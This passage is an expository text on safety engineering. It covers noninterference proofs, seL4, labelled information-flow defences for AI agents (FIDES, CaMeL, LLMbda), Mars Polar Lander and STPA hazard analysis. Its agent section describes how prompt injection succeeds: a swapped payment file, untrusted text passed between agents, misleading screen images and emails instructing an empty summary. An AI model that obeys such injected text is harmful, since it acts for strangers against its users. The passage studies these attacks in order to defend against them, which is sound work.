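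With a list of permitted answers, software can reject any other answer, regardless of what the AI model is trying to achieve. The counterfactual design does not limit what the model writes in this way. It relies on the model choosing its answers to maximise exactly the design's reward, and on the scoring system being impossible to manipulate. If training has produced a model with some other aim, its readers have no more protection than the readers of any other text.

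## Proofs that information does not flow, used in place of proofs about outcomes

The university laboratory's containment layer keeps its agent within a budget, but it does little to keep the survey answers secret. If one participant earns €52,300, the agent could reveal this without breaking any of the laboratory's rules by renting server time worth exactly €52.30, a figure the hosting company would see on its invoice.

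Proving that no participant suffers from a leak would require describing everyone who might see an answer and what they might do with it. A proof about information flow avoids this by showing that outsiders would have observed exactly the same things if the answers had been different. This condition concerns only the interface, so the proof doesn't need to describe the hosting company.

### Noninterference

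Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the standard definition of this condition, *noninterference*, in 1982. One party does not interfere with another if nothing it does can change what the other later observes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states the definition for a machine with these parts:

- a set of states, including an initial state s₀, a set of actions and a set of outputs
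- step(s, a), the state that follows when action a happens in state s
- output(s, a), the result that action a returns in state s
- run(s, α), the state that the machine reaches from s after a sequence of actions α
- security domains, such as users, with dom(a) standing for the domain that performs a
- a policy, which lists the pairs of domains u and v for which u may interfere with v

The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action by a domain that may not interfere with v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a:

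output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

The left side is the result a user gets after everyone has acted, and the right side is the result she would get if the domains that may not interfere with her had done nothing.

Suppose Ann, who handles the survey answers, and Ben, a visitor, share a computer with a single bit of memory, which starts at 0. Ben's actions are allowed to affect what Ann sees, but not the reverse. If Ann can set the bit to 1 and Ben can read it, the machine is not secure, because Ben reads 1 after Ann sets the bit, whereas purging her action from the sequence would leave the bit at 0.

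Now suppose Ben can set, clear and read the bit, while Ann can only read it. Ann's reads never change the bit, so deleting them from a sequence doesn't change the result Ben gets, and the machine is secure. Ann can see what Ben writes, but the policy allows that.

The definition also covers routes that nobody thought to list. If Ann's read locks the bit for a moment, so that Ben's next read returns "busy", Ann has signalled to Ben without writing anything. A rule that forbids her to write would not stop this, but the machine fails Rushby's test, because Ben would have got a 0 or a 1 if Ann had done nothing. Lampson's file-locking trick works the same way. Rushby prefers noninterference to rules about access partly because people can easily build systems that technically satisfy such rules but are obviously insecure. But the definition covers only the outputs included in the mathematical description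 of the machine. If Ann's work makes Ben's read slower, and the description doesn't include speed, the equation is still true.

### Checking one step at a time

Nobody can test the equation on every sequence of actions, because there are infinitely many. Goguen and Meseguer's *unwinding theorem* replaces it with conditions on single steps. For each domain u, the engineers first decide which states look alike to u. This has to be an equivalence relation, so if s looks like t and t looks like r, then s looks like r. In Rushby's version, the machine is secure if it meets three conditions:

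- *Output consistency:* if two states look alike to the domain that performs a, then a returns the same output in both.
- *Step consistency:* if two states look alike to u, they still look alike to u after the same action happens in both.
- *Local respect:* if the domain that performs a may not interfere with u, then the states before and after a look alike to u.

We can see why these are enough by comparing two copies of the machine that start in the same state. The first copy performs every action in the sequence α, and the second skips the actions that are not allowed to affect Ben. When an action is allowed to affect Ben, both copies perform it, and by step consistency they still look alike to him. When an action is not allowed to affect him, only the first copy performs it. By local respect, that copy looks the same to Ben as it did before, so it still looks like the second copy. At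 the end the two copies look alike to Ben, so by output consistency he gets the same result from either.

In the example, suppose two states look alike to Ben if the bit has the same value in both. Local respect then fails on the machine where Ann can set the bit, because her action changes the bit from 0 to 1.

Step consistency rules out delayed leaks. Suppose Ann can write only to a hidden bit, but Ben can copy that bit into the shared one. Ann's write respects the policy locally because it doesn't change the shared bit. But two states that differ only in the hidden bit look alike to Ben only until he copies it, which violates step consistency. If the engineers instead classified those states as looking different to Ben, Ann's write would violate local respect.

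### Pairs of runs

An auditor can tell from a single trace whether the laboratory's agent spent more than €500, but to tell whether Ann interfered with Ben, she has to compare the trace with what would have happened if Ann had done something else. Suppose Ann sets the bit and Ben reads 1. This is a leak if Ben would otherwise have read 0, but he has learned nothing if the machine always returns 1 when he reads.

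In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements of this more general kind *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property of traces is a set of permitted traces, and a program satisfies it if each of the program's traces belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it can constrain all of a program's traces taken together.

This makes noninterference harder to enforce than a spending limit. Software that monitors one run has no access to the other runs it would need for comparison. It can enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference, such as "send nothing after opening the survey file", but that rule also blocks messages that would reveal nothing.

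Noninterference is harder to carry over from a design to a program. In Jackson's account, a program that does only some of what the specification S allows still satisfies the requirement R, but such a program can violate noninterference. Suppose a specification says that Ben's read may return either 0 or 1 and leaves the choice to the programmer. The specification satisfies noninterference, because Ben may see either value whatever Ann does. But a programmer could meet it by always returning Ann's secret bit. Engineers therefore have to prove noninterference either for the finished program or for a specification that leaves no such choice open.

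### Releasing information on purpose

Few useful systems satisfy strict noninterference. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the right one, and the laboratory collects its answers in order to publish averages that depend on them.

Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. Messages arrive in plain text on the side he calls Red. Their bodies go through an encryption unit, but their headers go through a bypass unencrypted because the network's switches have to read the addresses. The other side, Black, puts the headers and encrypted bodies back together and sends the messages out. The policy is that information may pass from Red to Black only through the encryption unit or the bypass. This policy is *intransitive* because Red may affect the encryption unit and the encryption unit may affect Black, but Red may not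 affect Black directly.

The original definition gives the wrong result here. Because Red may not interfere with Black directly, purge deletes every action by Red, and the equation then requires Black to behave as if no message had ever arrived. Haigh and Young repaired the definition by keeping an action by Red in the sequence if a later action by the encryption unit or the bypass could have carried its effect to Black. Rushby describes the same pattern in military systems, where information may move from Top Secret to Confidential only through a trusted "downgrader".

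Proofs about intransitive policies establish which route the information takes. Rushby notes that specifying what the components on the route must do is a separate problem. The device would still satisfy the policy if the encryption unit passed every message through unchanged. In the laboratory, a proof might show that answers to the salary survey leave the computer only through a program that publishes departmental averages, but the average for a department with one member would still reveal her salary.

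### The seL4 proof

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published a machine-checked proof of an information-flow property for the 8,830 lines of C that make up the operating-system core seL4. Earlier proofs of this kind had covered hand-written descriptions of such systems, so a programming mistake could still have caused a leak. Murray and colleagues assumed that every program running on seL4 after start-up is malicious, and that all these programs work together to get information out of the partitions (separate compartments) where it belongs.

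The proof first required a change to the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. The old scheduler chose by priority, so a program in one partition could affect when programs in another partition ran. The new one gives each partition a fixed slice of time in a set, repeating order, and uses priorities only within a partition. The only other change to the C code was a small one to make the proof easier.

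The theorem is about pairs of runs. If two states that the system can reach agree on the scheduler's data and on everything from which a partition p may receive information in the next n steps, then p's contents must be the same after n steps from either state. The property hides what other partitions have been doing, but not how long they have been running, because the fixed rota reveals that anyway.

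Murray and colleagues proved this for a more abstract specification of seL4, then relied on an earlier proof that the C code follows that specification. They estimate that this saved about nine-tenths of the work. But the specification had the difficulty described above, because it left open some choices that programs could observe. Settling those choices took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

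The work also uncovered routes for information that surprised people who had known seL4 for years. The system deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so giving up its own permission might reveal to a partition whether another partition still held one. The fix was to keep a spare copy of every such permission where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever holds the last one. The way seL4 delivers interrupts (signals from devices) was another route, so the proof requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, and programs have to check devices repeatedly instead.

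In Jackson's terms, the environment assumption E was that the compiler, the linker, 450 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work correctly, that devices do not write directly to memory, and that the partitions are configured properly. These are facts about computers, and engineers can check them without knowing what anyone would do with a secret.

The proof does not cover leaks through timing. When two partitions share a cache, the processor's small store of recently used data, one can slow the other down by filling it. A partition can also overrun its time slice by making a request to the system just before the slice ends. Murray and colleagues discussed clearing or dividing the cache and refusing requests near the end of a slice, but left the choice to whoever installs the system because all of these measures reduce performance. They thought that timing leaks could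 be slowed but not completely prevented on ordinary modern hardware.

Later work has dealt with parts of this list. Thomas Sewell and colleagues checked seL4's compiled machine code against its C code, which largely removes the need to trust the compiler. In 2019 Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues built an experimental version of seL4 with "time protection", which divides the shared cache between partitions, clears the smaller caches at every switch between partitions, and makes each switch take the same time. This works only if the processor has a way to clear everything a partition leaves behind, and some of the processors they tried did not.

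### Labels on an AI agent's data

An AI agent that reads emails and web pages may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in them, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The requirement that protects against it is *integrity*, which means that what outsiders write does not affect what the agent does. Confidentiality restricts information flow in the opposite direction, so that secrets do not affect what outsiders see.

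*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels all the data an agent handles. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read an item, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is also untrusted.

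Before the agent calls a tool, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows actions with serious consequences only if the decision to take them depended on trusted data alone. Another allows the agent to send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

Since nobody can tell which parts of its input a language model used, FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of all its input. A single untrusted email would then make the rest of the conversation untrusted and block most useful actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted items in variables, which the main language model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. To get information about an item, the main model can query a second, quarantined language model that has no tools. FIDES can limit the answer to "yes" or "no", so that a stranger's email can affect the next step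 by at most one bit.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, separates the two language models more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. A quarantined model then extracts values, such as an address, from untrusted text. Software runs the plan, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks every tool call against a policy.

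Nikolaou and colleagues point out that such checks come late and cover one call at a time. Their own system translates the plan into a finite-state machine and checks it before any tool runs. It can therefore check requirements such as "every ticket that the agent opens is eventually closed". *Kairos* showed that a monitor that only releases or refuses actions cannot enforce this kind of requirement. The translation allows more repetitions of a loop than may actually happen, so the system sometimes rejects a safe plan.

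The guarantees are weaker than noninterference in different ways. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent reads Ann's salary and books a meeting with her bank only if the figure is low, the booking reveals that her salary is low, even though it doesn't include the figure. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because in practice it would forbid almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

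Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that a stronger guarantee is possible. They designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and proved a form of noninterference in Lean for all programs in the language, including programs that a language model writes during the run. Because language models are random, the theorem concerns probabilities. Changing the secrets cannot change the probabilities of what an observer sees, except by changing how often the program fails to finish. Let d₀ and d₁ be the probabilities of not finishing with two different secrets, and let Δ be half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each observation. Then:

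Δ ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2

If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, Δ is at most 0.03. If it always finishes, the probabilities are identical.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. It can miss information that an observer gets from a step the program did not take, and the loop that retries a failed plan is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. CaMeL had no theorem that would have exposed these gaps.

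Another gap appears when agents call other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that a group of agents was still open to attack even when CaMeL protected each one. One agent may correctly treat a piece of text as untrusted, then include it in a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any such group of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Its remedy is to send instructions and data separately and keep the labels attached. Agent memory raises a similar problem, because text that an agent stores may later look like its own knowledge. *PerMIT* (2026) uses Lean to check integrity theorems for stored memory.

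### Task completion and attacks

A system that refuses every action resists every attack, so security results mean little without results on useful work. The table gives both, from tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while some of the data contain injected instructions. The figures from Costa and colleagues are averages over all four settings with GPT-4o. Those from Garby and colleagues are for banking alone with GPT-5.2, so the two sets are not comparable.

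| Test | System | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Ordinary agent | 84% | 152 |
| | Ordinary agent with policies | 42% | 0 |
| | FIDES without policies | 61% | 21 |
| | FIDES with policies | 50% | 0 |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without policies | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| | CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| | Randori | 75% | 2 of 432 |

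In both tests, policies stopped every attack but also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. FIDES lost less of this work than the ordinary agent because hiding untrusted text in variables keeps the rest of the conversation trusted. Without policies, CaMeL still resisted nearly every attack. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack requires an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Writing the plan before reading any untrusted data generally defeats those attacks.

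Randori is the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in their own language. It completes more tasks because its planner may *endorse* certain untrusted values, which means relabelling them as trusted. The planner decides this before it sees any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability and ran the test with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed tasks fell from 36 of 48 to 30. The banking results come from only 16 different tasks, each run three times, so the percentages are rough.

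Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specifies. The attacker replaced the contents of the file with a different payment request. The file still determined the payment, as the user intended, so a policy could have blocked the attacks only by forbidding the agent to act on the file at all.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of agents using five language models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. None succeeded in 949 attempts per model when labels also passed between agents. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and passing labels between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85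 points. GPT-5.5, one of those two, resisted every attack without protection, but the attack test did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

Much of the lost work is lost because an agent that has to plan before it looks cannot add a step when it finds something unexpected. *APPA* (2026) lets a blocked action go ahead if someone with the authority approves it, and each approval covers only that action.

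### From flows to outcomes

The laboratory's real concern is an outcome, for example that Ann's employer does not find out what she told the survey about her health. Let s be the secret answers, p all the other data that the program receives, and o what the employer sees of its output. If the program satisfies noninterference and always finishes, then P(o | s, p) = P(o | p), and by Bayes's rule:

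P(s | o, p) = P(o | s, p) × P(s | p) / P(o | p) = P(s | p)

So an employer who already knows p learns nothing more about s from seeing o, however clever or determined he is. This is a strong result, and proving it requires no description of the employer.

Noninterference does not guarantee the outcome Ann wants, which is that her employer does not learn of her illness. He may hear about it from a colleague. He may also learn of it from the program, if he did not already know the public data. Suppose Ann has written publicly about her treatment, and the agent finds the page and mentions it in a report. The report would have been the same whatever Ann had told the survey, so the program satisfies noninterference. To conclude that the employer will not learn of her illness, we must also assume that he has no other source and that the public data do not reveal it.

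An integrity proof shows that the laboratory's agent chooses its actions based only on trusted data and any exceptions in the policy, whatever strangers write online. Without the proof, the laboratory would have to assume that nobody on the internet has written anything that could make the agent misbehave, and that assumption would be very hard to defend.

An action can depend only on trusted data and still do harm. The user may ask for something harmful, or the language model may misunderstand a harmless request. Costa and colleagues mention that models make mistakes even when all their data are trusted, and that when an agent has a quarantined model summarise emails for a Slack message, one of the emails could contain an instruction to write an empty summary. In one of their tests, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions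 were untrusted, so the agent did not read them. It judged a payment suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. This counted as a success, but the agent would presumably have done the same if the description had shown that the payment was the rent.

An attacker may also be able to choose between permitted actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that use a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The planner has no access to the screen, so it writes a plan with a branch for each expected situation, about 40 on average. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker cannot add a branch, but a misleading picture on a web page can make the quarantined model misclassify the situation, so that the agent takes the wrong branch. A policy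 on tool calls helps little, because the same click may close a notice on one page and delete a file on another.

Integrity can conflict with a good outcome. Noninterference requires a program to act the same way whatever the forbidden data contain, but the right action sometimes depends on those data. Suppose a hospital's prescribing program treats documents from patients as untrusted, and a patient uploads a letter from a foreign clinic saying she is allergic to penicillin. If the letter is not allowed to affect the prescription, the program must prescribe the same drug whether or not the letter mentions an allergy. It could avoid penicillin for everyone, but then patients who need penicillin would go without it. The hospital could instead have a nurse check each letter and mark it as trusted, but the patient's safety would then depend on how well the nurse checks.

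## The view that safety belongs to the whole system in use

If a hospital has a nurse check every uploaded letter, the nurse is part of what keeps its patients safe. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who testified about the Therac-25, thinks safety is an *emergent property* of every complex system. In her view, it arises from the way the parts interact, including the people and organisations, and is not a property of a program or any other single part.

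Engineers have traditionally analysed danger by estimating how often each component of a system fails and combining the results into a figure for the whole. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions this method requires, including that components operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. Older electromechanical equipment met these conditions closely enough. But the maker of one airliner's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, and in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Valves should have let the smoke out, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them.

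Leveson also distinguishes safety from *reliability*, which means doing what the specification requires. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as specified and disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. In another case, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile, as instructed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software instead fired a live missile that was in a better position. The software's designers had written it to make such substitutions, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew.

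### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999, a NASA spacecraft called Mars Polar Lander entered the Martian atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had decided not to have it transmit data during the descent, so investigators had to work from the design and from tests. The most likely cause, according to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), was that the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission.)

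Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two consecutive "touchdown" readings from one leg as a landing.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement often caused a sensor to falsely indicate touchdown for a moment. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two consecutive readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never did. JPL had engineers unfold the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The longest false signals in the two tests lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, and either would have caused a crash in a real landing.

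After two such readings, the software stored the value "touchdown" for that leg and never erased it. At 40 metres, it began to act on the sensors, first ruling out as broken any that already read "touchdown". The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed. But the stored value remained, so the software shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

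One of the requirements for the whole spacecraft should have prevented this. It was that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that the engineers later changed to 40. They meant it to guard against false signals but did not say so, and it was left out of the software specification. The programmers were also required to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions.

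Leveson and Thomas present this as an accident in which no component failed, whereas JPL calls it a software error. They disagree about which document counts as the specification. The program arguably met the software specification, but it violated the spacecraft requirement that the specification was supposed to include. In Jackson's terms, a proof that the program met the specification (S) could have succeeded, but a proof of the requirement (R) would have needed the assumption that a sensor signals touchdown only on the ground. Engineers who had tested the legs knew this was false.

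Several people came close to finding the mistake, which was later repaired with one line of code. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 produced the false signal, and two weeks later the programmers reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. The team corrected the wiring but did not unfold the legs again. After the loss, an engineer testing the next lander accidentally pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the software later cut the engines.

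JPL also reports that the project had about half the budget of the previous Mars lander, that much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week and a few worked 80, and that many key technical areas depended on a single person. Leveson considers these facts as much a part of the accident as the missing line.

### Safety as control

Leveson's account of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A *safety constraint* is a condition that the system has to maintain, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A *controller* enforces such constraints by sending *control actions* to a process and receiving *feedback* from it. Controllers can be people, programs or organisations, and they usually form a hierarchy. For example, air traffic controllers instruct pilots, pilots command the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates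 the brakes. This *control structure* shows who can send which commands and information to whom, without assuming that the commands are obeyed.

Each controller acts on its own picture of the process, which Leveson calls a process model in a machine and a mental model in a person. Accidents often happen because this picture is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a lander whose computer takes the unsafe action of disabling the thrusters in the air because its process model wrongly places the spacecraft on the ground. On Mars Polar Lander, the process model was the stored value. Correct readings from the same sensor were available for about a minute, but the program did not use them to update the value.

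A mistaken understanding of the system can also turn a small problem into a large one. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed softly in Moscow in a crosswind. As at Warsaw, the system did not register the aircraft's weight on its wheels, so reverse thrust was unavailable. The pilots thought reverse thrust would come on as it always did, so they quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

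Sometimes the picture is wrong because feedback is missing. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator left out this movement, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best solution was to add the missing movement to the software, rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

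### An AI assistant for nurses

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses these ideas to identify possible accidents before they happen. Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to advise its nurses on medication. A nurse asks whether a patient may have another dose. The assistant reads the electronic chart and recommends giving the dose or waiting, and the nurse decides.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** A *loss* is anything that the people concerned find unacceptable. The hospital lists two:

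- L-1: A patient dies or is injured.
- L-2: A patient suffers pain that treatment would have relieved.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and that the designers have some power to prevent. They cannot control how well a patient's kidneys work, but they can influence how much of a drug reaches the patient. They identify two hazards:

- H-1: A patient has more of a drug in the body than he or she can tolerate (L-1).
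- H-2: A patient goes without a drug that he or she needs (L-1, L-2).

The analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, for example that no patient may have more of a drug in their body than they can tolerate. They can also add constraints for cases where prevention fails, for example that if a patient does get too much, the staff must notice and treat it in time.

**Step 2: the control structure.** The analysts set out who controls what, and what information comes back.

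| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Staff and assistant | Set staffing; choose which drugs the assistant covers | Incident reports |
| Doctor | Nurse | Prescribes, changes or stops a drug | The chart; calls from the nurse |
| Assistant | Nurse | Recommends a dose or recommends waiting | The chart; the nurse's questions |
| Nurse | Patient | Gives a dose or holds it back | The patient's breathing and complaints |

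As the table shows, the assistant has no information about what the nurse did or how the patient responded until somebody updates the chart.

The analysts list the assistant as controlling the nurse, which may seem odd because the nurse is free to ignore it. Leveson and Thomas think such choices seldom affect the result. If the analysts instead treated the recommendation as feedback to the nurse, they would find the same problems in step 4, when they asked what happens if feedback is late or missing.

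The third step is to identify unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Suppose the doctor allows this patient one dose of morphine every four hours, and another patient is on a morphine drip.

| Kind | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant does not recommend a dose when one is due and the patient is in severe pain | H-2 |
| Provided | The assistant recommends a dose when the patient had one less than four hours ago | H-1 |
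| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant recommends a dose before the nurse has checked the patient's breathing | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The assistant goes on recommending the drip after the patient's breathing has slowed | H-1 |

The last kind applies only to actions that continue over time. Each entry has to state the real condition, not the controller's information about it. For example, "when the patient had a dose less than four hours ago" is a correct way to state the condition even if the chart shows no such dose.

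Each unsafe action also yields a constraint. The constraint from the second row is that the assistant must never recommend morphine to a patient who has had any in the past four hours. In Jackson's terms, this is still a requirement, not a specification, because the program can read the chart but cannot observe what the patient has received.

In step 4, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. Suppose a recovery-room nurse gives the patient 5 mg of morphine at 1.30 p.m., after an operation. The recovery room keeps its own records, which reach the main chart within an hour. At 2 p.m., a ward nurse asks the assistant about morphine. The last dose on the chart was at 9 a.m., so the assistant recommends another 5 mg. The patient has then received 10 mg in half an hour and may stop breathing, even though every part does what its specification requires.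 The records arrive on time, the assistant applies the four-hour rule correctly to the chart, and the nurse follows its advice.

The analysts also ask how a safe action might have no effect. For example, the assistant may correctly recommend waiting, but the nurse gives the dose anyway because she has so often seen it recommend waiting without good reason.

These scenarios lead to more specific constraints:

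- Recovery staff must enter every dose in the main chart before the patient leaves the room.
- If a patient has arrived from another room within the past hour, the assistant must tell the nurse to phone that room before it recommends a dose.
- Managers must review how often nurses overrule the assistant, and why.

The first constraint changes the environment, which makes "the chart lists every dose" a better assumption. The second is a specification that a programmer can meet, provided the chart records when patients move. The third gives managers feedback they lacked. The phone call also delays pain relief (hazard H-2), so the analysts have to go back to step 3 with the new design.

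### Comparison with older methods

The main older methods are fault trees and failure-mode analysis. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure-mode analysis starts from each component and traces what would happen if it failed.

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with these methods. In all of them, they report, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all, and it took much less time and money. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the analysts could not work backwards from the answer. But Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, and they give no figures, referring readers to workshop presentations for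 details. Without knowing how many analysts took part, how experienced they were and how long they had, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the method rather than the analysts.

Mars Polar Lander provides some evidence for the older methods, because it shows that a fault tree can lead people to faults in software. Before the landing, JPL set up a team of more than 50 senior experts, who drew up a fault tree for the descent that included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The manufacturer described how it had designed and tested the software, and the team was satisfied. After the loss, a fault tree also led investigators to two mistakes in the software that was meant to switch to a backup radio receiver. An STPA team would have asked what could make the computer register a landing in mid-air, but the same manufacturer might have given it the same reassuring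 answer.

### What STPA leaves unproved

STPA does not prove that a system is safe. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as "provably complete", but this means only that there is no fifth kind. A team using STPA could still fail to consider the recovery room.

Leveson answers that proofs miss most of the problem. In her February 2020 column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She added that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, as Smith also argued, and that no complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems exist. Hoare had similarly told a workshop in 1996 that the failures of large, critical programs had nearly always come from poor requirements analysis or poor management.

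Her first claim fits the accidents at Warsaw and on Mars fairly well. The claim about complete models is true, but a proof needs only the facts relevant to its conclusion, such as how far Jackson's lift coasts.

The column also criticised a National Academies report for supposedly proposing that engineers design the software first and work out the requirements later. The report's editors, Daniel Jackson, Millett and colleagues, replied that it recommended the opposite. They want safety requirements to shape the design, and engineers to build a system with the argument for its safety already in mind. Leveson apologised and said she must have confused the report with something else. Both sides therefore agree that safety has to come first in the design.

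STPA and proof can also work together. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas proposes writing STPA results in a formal language so that software can check them for gaps and contradictions and generate precise requirements. He lists applications to a radiation therapy machine, adaptive cruise control and an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft.

The nursing assistant shows how such a check might help. Suppose the analysts consider whether the last dose was less than four hours ago and whether the patient is in severe pain. For each of the four combinations, they record whether recommending a dose is hazardous and whether not recommending one is. If the patient had a dose two hours ago and is in severe pain, both are hazardous, so no program that can only recommend a dose or recommend waiting can satisfy all the constraints. Software can find this conflict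 before anyone has built the assistant. The hospital then has to add a third option, such as calling the doctor. Once the constraints are consistent, programmers can try to prove that the containment layer or the assistant's other software enforces the constraints that concern the interface.

Another complaint is that STPA produces no probabilities. It is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas deliberately do not ask how likely the worst case is. They argue that failure rates make sense for parts that wear out at random, but not for software or people. A program with a bug will fail in the same way whenever the same conditions arise. This is a fair criticism of many published failure rates. But a hospital that can afford only one of the three changes above still has to choose, and STPA lets it rank scenarios by the severity of the loss, not by how often they will happen. The hospital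 could estimate one part of P(not E) by counting how often patients arrive from the recovery room with a dose missing from the chart, an event it would have identified through STPA.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, says that beginners can get stuck when they write scenarios. He proposes a more formal procedure with a fixed structure for each scenario and a way for reviewers to look for gaps. This should help a team use what it knows, but it cannot supply a fact that nobody on the team knows. The hospital therefore has to include a recovery room nurse in the analysis, just as the Mars project should have included the sensor engineer.

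### Safety before and after the use is known

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to study how people might lose control of AI systems, and cites work by Rismani and colleagues (2024), Mylius (2025) and Barrett and colleagues (2026). One of the paper's constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the AI model in use.

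This constraint applies to an organisation as much as to an AI model. Suppose the supplier of the nursing assistant replaces its AI model with a more capable one, which starts to suggest changes to prescriptions as well as the timing of doses, but the nurses are trained to check only the timing. The hospital now violates the constraint, even if the new model does better than the old one in every test. The constraint is also hard to enforce, because it refers to the model's *actual* capabilities and the hospital has only test results. In STAMP's terms, the managers may be getting poor feedback.

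In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two traditions. *Downstream* safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people who move unpredictably. If the same robot works in a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. *Upstream* safety is what developers of general-purpose AI models do before they know how the models will be used. They test what a model can do, ask experts to attack it, and add safeguards to the model itself.

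Downstream engineers used to look mainly for failures and assume that a system working as intended was safe. McDermid and colleagues report that these engineers now also examine the "safety of the intended function", especially in cars. This brings much of traditional engineering closer to Leveson's position.

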